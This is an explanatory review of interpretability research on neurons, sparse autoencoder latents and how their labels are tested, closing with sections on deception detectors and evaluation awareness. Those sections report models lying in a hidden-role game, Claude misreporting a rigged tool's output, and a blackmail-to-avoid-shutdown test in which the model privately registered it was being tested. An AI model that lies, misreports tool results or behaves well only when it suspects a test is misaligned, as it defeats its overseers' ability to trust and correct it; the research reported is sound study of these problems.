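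In the layer with cats, cars and dogs, a later neuron would need weights along (0.6, −0.8) to read the car back. Without such a neuron, a probe could still find the car direction, but the network wouldn't use it, so it would be a feature in the sense used here, not a representation. This is a good reason to withdraw the original example, but it is weaker evidence about other networks, because researchers have traced few circuits from start to finish, and a circuit may be unpublished only because nobody has looked for it.

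Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were, even though the model size and training data stayed the same. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, they should have stayed that way. Cammarata found similar results in versions that covered a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds.

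This resembles latent splitting, except that the network itself makes the division, rather than a second network trained on its activations. So whether the right unit is "car" or a particular kind of car has an answer for each network, even if it has no general answer.

### From image models to language models

Language models have far more to represent than image classifiers, so clean neurons are more surprising in language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. By this estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job,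 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on what counts as one subject. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only its strongest responses gives one subject, but including the weak ones gives several related subjects. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figures as a rough guide.

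Cammarata thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that grow by stages during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. The neuron's history explains the combination, but later layers have no access to that history. If the neuron responds equally to "iy" and "do it yourself", the model needs other neurons to distinguish them.

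*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study that followed the essay and came from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered much more than the others, and short written descriptions predicted when neurons would be active. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

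A neuron can have a single effect on the output even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the software is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't include "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

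"John" is a good name for what this neuron does, but not for a person it represents, because the two answers share only a word. The low figure for unrelated concepts therefore doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes the same word in many unrelated contexts.

### What the critics dispute

The essay's sceptics mostly doubt how much it changes. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The later study by Tigges and colleagues weakens Potts's complaint that the essay is little more than a hunch, but doesn't address Hilton's criticism.

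Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives some idea of the gap by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. A researcher could correctly describe all 286,000 neurons and still not know how they combine to produce the next word.

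inneratom-ai also found that the mixture-of-experts design can make neurons look cleaner than they are. If a model sends mostly numbers to one expert, most neurons in that expert will seem to be about numbers, even if they would respond to other things too. In two such models, sorting the tokens into groups with a simple statistical method, without using the model's own assignments, made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

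The choice of test text is another problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters praises the Goodfire work but notes that people wanted interpretability partly to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations. A 2.9% average rise in loss on ordinary text could hide much greater damage on a few unusual prompts, where weak activations that hardly matter in a news article might be important.

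### Clean neurons, crowded stream

The two sides may disagree partly because they studied different parts of the model. Cammarata and Tigges's group studied neurons in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately and applies a non-linear function to each neuron. Korznikov's and Heap's groups trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, where researchers don't generally expect individual entries to be interpretable.

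Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress features by overlapping their directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has a greater need for compression. For example, a model with 30 layers of 8,000 neurons has 240,000 neurons writing to a residual stream that may have only 2,000 or 3,000 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Finally, Linsefors cites results from a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. The MLPs had fewer active components than neurons, the reverse of what you would expect if each MLP represented more features than it has neurons.

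On this view, Cammarata can be right about neurons while SAEs remain useful for the stream. But Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, and neurons may offer another way to read the stream. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds, researchers could describe part of what the stream contains by listing the neurons that wrote to it. They wouldn't have to train an SAE, but the list could be long because many neurons contribute to each fact.

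### Computation without features

Both sides assume that a model consists of parts with meanings, but disagree about where to find them. Smith questions the assumption. The strong feature hypothesis, as Smith calls it, combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction, taken alone, means something a person can understand. If both claims were true, a big enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model.

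A program needs variables that don't stand for anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which tracks the current repetition rather than a concept like "dog" or "plural". If a model had such a counter, researchers who looked for a common subject in the texts that activate it might find none. They would probably call it uninterpretable, although its job is simple once you know the procedure.

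A system can also follow a rule without storing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. To choose a legal chess move, a player might picture the board, but then has to work out which moves are legal on the imagined board. If each step required consulting another internal representation, the player would never move. At some point the system has to act correctly without consulting one. A network could therefore have tacit knowledge of how knights move because many small computations together produce legal knight moves, even though no direction represents the rule. Othello-GPT may work this way. It represents the discs explicitly but seems to follow the game through many local rules.

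A direction's meaning can depend on what the model is doing. Smith used SAEs on small Pythia models to study sentences with relative clauses, such as "The boy that holds the keys". Several latents seemed to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. But the examples that most strongly activated these latents across the whole dataset suggested that many of them had a narrower role. Someone who named the latents from those examples would have missed that the model was using them to tell singular from plural.

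## How a pattern gets its label, and how to test the label

Most labels for neurons and latents come from the texts that activate them most strongly. This method is popular because it takes little work, but it would have misled someone about Smith's singular and plural latents. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to study one at a time, so a language model usually writes the labels and often grades them too.

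### Collect, describe, score

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model that limits how many neurons can be active at once, and labels its neurons using the usual steps. The researchers picked 100 neurons at random. For each one, they showed GPT-4o-mini the passages on which the neuron was most active and asked for a description. They then gave it 20 new passages, 10 on which the neuron was active and 10 on which it was inactive, and had it sort them using only the description. It sorted 86.6% of the passages correctly on average. The paper reports that this is 43% higher than the score for an ordinary model with a similar loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model. Guessing would get 50%. The labels included planning verbs such as "brainstorm", the moral at the end of a story, and loud noises.

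Researchers call this detection scoring. In simulation scoring, an older method that takes more compute, a language model uses the label to predict the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Heap and colleagues mostly used a third method, fuzzing, in which a model is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activated the unit.

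EleutherAI, a research group, points out that simulation scoring can give high scores to labels that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't", but its label is just "stop". In 1,000 tokens, "stop" appears ten times, six of them after "don't". The label wrongly predicts activity on the other four, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.77 because both are zero on the remaining 990 tokens.

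All three scores measure how well a label predicts when a unit is active. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a small model to write such labels cheaply and published one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The labels were about as good as a human expert's by automated measures. But a label could get a perfect score on any of these tests and still give no information about how the neuron affects the output.

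*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, treating each label as two claims. The first was that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the named concept and on no others. The second was that the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. Even the most confident labels had high error rates on the first claim and little or no support for the second. Labelling has improved since 2023, but a good result on one claim still isn't evidence for the other.

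### The texts at the top

The examples that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual part of what it responds to. A neuron might have an activation of 9 on "explosion", 4 on "concert" and 1 on "whisper". You would call it a neuron for loud noises if you saw only the top examples, but the full range suggests that it responds to sounds in general, and more strongly to louder ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tries to capture the full range by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, then testing how well the description predicts the size of the activation, not only whether the neuron is on.

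Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. A label for strong activations can therefore cover most of what a neuron does, as long as we state that it applies only to those activations.

The top texts also depend on which collection of text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons in different collections, including 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that each collection covers only a small part of possible English.

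Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.7 times how much a sentence is about sport plus 0.7 times how much it is about law. In a sports newspaper, the sentences that activate it most will all be about sport, and in court records they will all be about law. A sentence about a lawsuit over a football transfer would activate the neuron twice as strongly as a sentence about only sport or only law, but neither collection may contain one. Two researchers, each using one collection, could therefore write labels that fit every example they saw but none of the other's.

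Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. testingthewaters would also include gibberish, system prompts, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. If the top texts fall into distinct groups, researchers can label each group separately, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does. In one of its examples, a neuron gets one label for causes and another for prepositions.

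Researchers who start with a concept and look for matching neurons have a similar problem. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) treats every such search as a set of example texts plus a rule for scoring the activations they produce. A neuron that is active on nearly all computer code will also be active on examples of for loops, so it can be mistaken for a neuron specific to for loops. The paper therefore also measures each neuron's activity on ordinary code.

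### The label is 95% accurate and mostly wrong

Detection tests often use equal numbers of passages that activate a unit and passages that don't. In ordinary text, a typical unit is inactive nearly all the time, so the same label will do much worse at finding passages that activate it.

Suppose a neuron fires (is clearly active) on 1% of passages, and its label is 95% accurate both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the neuron fires on 100, and the label matches 95 of them. The label also wrongly matches 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. In total, the label matches 590 passages, and the neuron fires on only 95 of them, or 16%.

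More generally, let r be the share of passages on which the unit fires, t the share of those that the label matches, and f the share of silent passages that it matches by mistake. Then the share of matches that are real is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

When r is small, the share of matches that are real depends mostly on f. For 90% of the matches to be real in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, or one mistake per 1,000 silent passages. Ten silent passages are too few to measure an error rate that low for a particular neuron. If the 86.6% accuracy in *Sparse Transformer* held for both firing and silent passages, only about 6% of the matches would be real for a neuron that fires on 1% of passages.

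A label with 16% real matches still has some value, since a matching passage is 16 times as likely as an average one to activate the neuron. But a passage's fit with the label isn't enough to conclude that the neuron fired. The reverse inference, from the neuron firing to the passage fitting the label, isn't safe either and needs its own error rates.

Random passages that don't activate the neuron also tend to be easy tests of its label. If a neuron responds only to greyhounds but is labelled "dogs", most of these passages will be about unrelated subjects such as tax or football, and the label will correctly predict no response. The mistake will show up only when someone tests the label on passages about other dogs, such as spaniels.

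Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for neurons and latents, gives two labels for one latent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One language model labelled it "John", and another described it as responding to the name John, or variants such as "Johnson", in a list of proper names. Both labels predict a response to a list that contains "John", but only the shorter one predicts a response to "John went to the shop", so that sentence can help test which label fits better. For another latent, Neuronpedia gives both "Christian theology" and a much narrower description, theological definitions of the form "X is the …". A sermon that contains no definitions would help to decide between them.

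### John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel

A label can describe a unit's trigger (what makes it active) or its effect (what it does to the output). The Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author shows how different these can be. Its automatic description, the kind that Choi and colleagues produce, unsurprisingly leaves out "John". The description is based on what the activating texts have in common, and here the common element is in the answers.

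Shone and Dunlap (2026) label neurons by what they add to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that each neuron of this kind adds its activation, a, times a fixed vector, w. The input changes a but not w, so an effect label describes w.

To get from w to words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this tool measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's present and future outputs, on average over many contexts. These averages form a matrix J for each layer. If W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token, then

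scores = W_U J w

and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that w makes more likely. The older logit lens leaves out J, as though every layer used the same coordinates as the last one, so it often fails in early layers.

The "John" neuron has its effect through negative activations, so it adds a vector pointing opposite to w. If w lowers the score for "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of −4 raises it by 2. Someone who applied the lens to w and forgot the sign would get the label backwards.

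The lens gives an average over contexts, which may not match what happens on a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements to the average. They got more reliable results by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate matrix to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

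Short effect labels look practical, since Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. But they also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. So "adds 'John'" is a reasonable label for this neuron, but "stores the author of the fourth Gospel" would be too strong, because Llama might well give the right answer without the neuron.

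A trigger label helps you guess which prompts will activate a neuron, and an effect label helps you guess what will happen when it activates. In the companion piece, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both kinds of information. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

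### "Primary" and "hair"

SAE latents have the same two sides. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both for 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. They first used the logit lens to list 20 tokens for each latent. A latent's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and pushed the latent hard. They then took the highest-ranked token on the list and calculated

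(1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is how much this value rises because of the push. The vocabulary is very large, so for a likely token the first factor is close to 1, and the score is roughly the increase in probability.

One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It was active on the word "primary", but pushing it did not make the model write about anything primary. With a very strong push, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". "Primary" is therefore a good trigger label for this latent but a bad effect label. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Pushing it by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, so "hair" is a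 good effect label, but it doesn't describe the tokens that activate the latent.

Few latents scored high on both measures. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Latents in between had low scores on both. A list of words may be the wrong kind of label for these middle latents, because their effects could depend on several later steps.

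When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, steering produced 1.1–1.4 listed words per short text, up from 0.5–0.6. This test is slightly circular, because both the output score and the word count use the same list. AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, is a better check. They tried two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
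| SAE steering without a filter, as Arad and colleagues ran it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement over AxBench's original results as two- to threefold, but the filter multiplied the score of their own unfiltered runs by only about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the improvement must come from other differences between the two experiments. Choosing latents by effect still clearly helped. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour aren't necessarily the best ones for producing it.

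An effect label should also state the strength of the push. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated task. These results show that a vector's effect at one strength can fail to predict its effect at another. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the directions researchers normally find may be less changeable.

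### Could a network that has learned nothing get the same label?

Méloux and colleagues gave a BERT model with random weights 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between the reviews' sentiment and the main directions along which each layer's activations varied. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a probe also appeared to find sentiment, even though the network had never been trained.

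Some of this is luck, because about 819 of every 16,384 latents unrelated to sentiment will pass a 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000003. Méloux and colleagues left out this kind of correction to show what happens without it, and they consider this the easy case.

Results that clearly beat chance but don't beat a random network, such as many of Heap and colleagues' scores for SAE labels, are harder to deal with. Researchers can handle them with a null test, which repeats the whole procedure on a network that can't have learned the property. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or use a partly trained copy, to find out whether the pattern was already in the word vectors that enter the network.

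Another quick check is to score one neuron using another neuron's label. If the score barely falls, the test is too easy. Labels for what triggers a unit need a different comparison from labels for the unit's effects. Comparing the trained network with a randomised one can show whether a trigger came from training. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions can show whether an effect is specific to the unit.

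Beating a random network is still a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. Several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. For example, the labels "John" and "John in a list of names" could both fit the trained network better than any random one, and the null test wouldn't help choose between them.

### Predicting a neuron, imitating it and setting it off

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions from the results. They then tested the descriptions in three ways, using harder tests than most labels get.

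In the first test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. This result rules out descriptions that have little to do with when the neuron fires. It is weaker evidence against descriptions that are too broad, because random text contains few passages that fit such a description but don't make the neuron fire. If the judge were 95% accurate both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't, the base-rate problem described above would also apply to a neuron that fires on 1% of passages.

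The researchers next tested whether a description could replace the neuron. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. They used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and measured how much of the damage the simulation repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation would lower it by 0.008, the description would lower it by about 0.006.

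A description fails this test if it identifies the right passages but the wrong words within them, or if it covers only activations the model doesn't need. The score measures the effect on the model, but the test mainly checks whether the description says when the neuron activates, because the simulation supplies only the activation and the model still multiplies it by the neuron's own fixed vector. A complete list of the contexts that activate the "John" neuron could therefore pass without containing the word "John".

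Finally, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions aren't just of things that tend to appear near the real trigger. If a neuron responded to tornadoes but was labeled "Colorado", a text full of Colorado place names shouldn't activate it that strongly. But the writer can also include the real trigger by accident. If a neuron labeled "plural" really responded to words that end in -s, a text written to test the label would be full of those words anyway.

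Finding one thing that activates a neuron doesn't rule out others. The researchers describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A test on common examples could easily miss a role like that, even though it might be the one that matters on an unusual prompt.

### Wording the label

These tests suggest a routine for writing a label, for example for the neuron that seemed to respond to loud noises:

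1. Describe only the trigger at first, and include the kind of text and the range of activations. "Strongly active on words for loud noises in news articles" is enough to begin with.
2. Think of another label that fits the same examples, such as "danger", and find passages on which the two disagree. A concert is loud but safe, and a gas leak is dangerous but quiet. If both labels survive, keep both.
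3. Test the label on ordinary text, where the neuron is usually silent, and report what share of the matching passages really activate it. Then try other kinds of text and a randomised network.
4. Describe the effect separately, with the strength of the intervention. "Raises the probability of 'bang' when doubled" doesn't commit you to saying that the model needs the neuron. For that, switch it off at its ordinary strength.
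5. Write "represents loudness" or "concept of loudness" only if the neuron has also passed the further tests for a representation or a concept.

A label for the Llama neuron that claims neither too much nor too little might be "adds 'John' when its activation is negative; known triggers include questions about a password cracker and a Gospel author".

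## Labels that safety decisions rest on: deception, truth and awareness of being tested

How much evidence a label needs depends on what people use it for. Getting the "John" label wrong would do little harm, but a developer may release a model partly because a pattern labeled "deception" stayed inactive throughout testing.

| Use of a "deception" label | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
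| A warning light that picks out transcripts for people to check | The pattern is stronger when the model deceives, including in new settings | Count missed lies and false alarms on kinds of deception that weren't in the training data |
| A control that makes the model more honest | Changing the pattern reduces deception without damaging much else | Suppress it, then check honesty and ordinary tasks |
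| An explanation of a particular false answer | The model used the pattern to produce that answer | Change the pattern and see whether the answer changes as the label predicts |
| A claim that the model intended to deceive someone | The model represents its answer as false, and gives it because of what the listener will believe | Change what the listener already knows and see whether the model changes its story |

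A probe can be good at flagging deception even if it detects something that only accompanies deception, as long as the two keep occurring together. A pattern used to explain a single answer must have affected that answer, but it needn't have the same effect elsewhere.

### Bluffing, whining and playing a part

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field doesn't yet have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

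A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on what the opponent will think. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

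Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario. The model may then be playing a deceptive character as instructed, without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may still be honest.

### Snails, slugs and silent latents

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels with a game in which lying helps a player win. Each model received the record of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It played the Fascist Leader, who would win if elected president, and the other players had just asked whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

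All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials. The prompt included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the models would have lied without it. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs instead of politics also lied, so the political theme wasn't necessary.

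The researchers then looked at sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in Gemma 2, whose labels a language model had written. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying. Of the latents they expected to respond, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably.

Researchers adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and hidden agendas in Llama 3.3 70B. The model was secretly the leader of the slugs, but it still claimed to be a snail, even when latents such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" were set to their minimum. Similar adjustments to a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

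There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lying, but also made the output much less coherent. Turning the latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" up to its maximum could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, so that label may have some connection to lying, at least at that strength.

The simplest explanation for the silent latents is that they are mislabelled. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal could reasonably get the label "deception and betrayal", but "I am a Liberal" isn't about betrayal, even when it is a lie. Automated labelling can easily confuse text about deception with deception itself.

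The labels might also be right while the pattern that matters is in a layer the SAE didn't cover, or is spread over many latents that each contribute a little. For Llama, the researchers used an SAE for a single layer.

A third possibility is that the model represents lying in a game differently from deceiving a user. If it treats the lie as part of a role, a latent for real deception *should* stay inactive. But Smith and colleagues' own example of strategic deception is a poker bluff, which also happens in a game.

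DeLeeuw and colleagues call for more control conditions. An informative one would assign the model the Snail role, so that "I am a Snail" is true. The game and the sentence would be the same, but a signal for lying should differ between the true and false versions. The feature labelled "Secrecy in interactions" might well be active in both, because every player has a hidden role.

They also gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the responses in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. The overall pattern of SAE activity separated the two groups. They take this as a sign that unlabelled latents can work where labelled ones fail. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". Making a trade involves writing about trades and refusing mostly doesn't, so the separation is weak evidence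 of a signal for wrongdoing, let alone for lying.

### Which lies resemble which

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on four different kinds of lie.

The scores below are AUROCs for linear probes. An AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B were trained on fabrications, and the probes for Gemma-2-27B were trained on all three kinds of lie.

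| What the model lies about | Mistral, early layer | Mistral, later layer | Gemma, raw activations | Gemma, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
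| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The probes transferred fairly well from fabrications to false claims about the model itself, but their scores were reversed on denials of hazardous knowledge. The AUROC there was 0.13, meaning that an honest answer got a higher deception score than a lie 87% of the time. With the usual cut-off, the early-layer Mistral probe caught 91% of the lies in the first test and 1% of those in the last. Reversing the probe's scores would fix the last test but make the probe fail the first.

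Mistral's activations did contain enough information to detect the denials. In an easier test, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and recorded the activations. A probe trained on half of these denials and half of the honest answers scored 0.94–0.95 on the rest.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. They also acknowledge that the training and test conversations differed a lot. The result could therefore also arise if the probe had partly learned to treat confident assertions as lies, because it would then score a denial as honest whether or not the model represented it as false.

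They also compared training sets for each kind of lie. In the early layer, exaggerations worked best for detecting false claims about the model itself, fabrications for wrong multiple-choice answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. In the later layer, fabrications worked best for false claims about the model, and omissions for both tests with harmful contexts. Omissions plausibly help with denied knowledge because both involve withholding something. For the secret about gender, the best training set contained none of the three. Mixing all three was never best, so training on more varied lies doesn't necessarily produce a more general detector.

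Probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly worse. Averaged over the seven kinds of probe, the scores on the four tests were 0.67, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.42 for latents, compared with 0.66, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.46 for raw activations. Converting the activations into latents seems to have kept most of the information the probes could use, without making lies easier to detect. So even when a few latents labelled "deception" don't activate, the rest of the dictionary may still contain information about lying.

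### From an activation to a sentence and back

With labelled latents, auditors can only find what is in the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that writes a new description for each activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short passages of English. The second, the reconstructor, uses only those passages to produce ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

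Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The English can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries that Claude had written, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check that the two copies hadn't developed a private code, they shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly.

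The descriptions can still contain invented details. For a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA's description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important with another method.

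Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The right answer to a calculation was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer. Attribution graphs, a separate method, confirmed that this earlier answer had more influence than the tool's. The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers conclude that Claude registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who just searched the NLA text for "deception" across the whole transcript would have missed that distinction.

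In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the score used to train NLAs. Suppose an NLA writes that an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second part could be false or missing without changing the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same during training.

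Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This directly improves only claims that someone can check against the text. They also found that with longer training, an NLA for the small model Qwen3-8B got better at reconstruction but worse at revealing the methods behind the model's answers to maths problems. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a better reconstruction isn't always a better explanation.

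### Did Claude know it was a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It didn't, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the NLA text for any of those tokens referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports this awareness in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-action transcripts,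 Claude never mentioned being tested.

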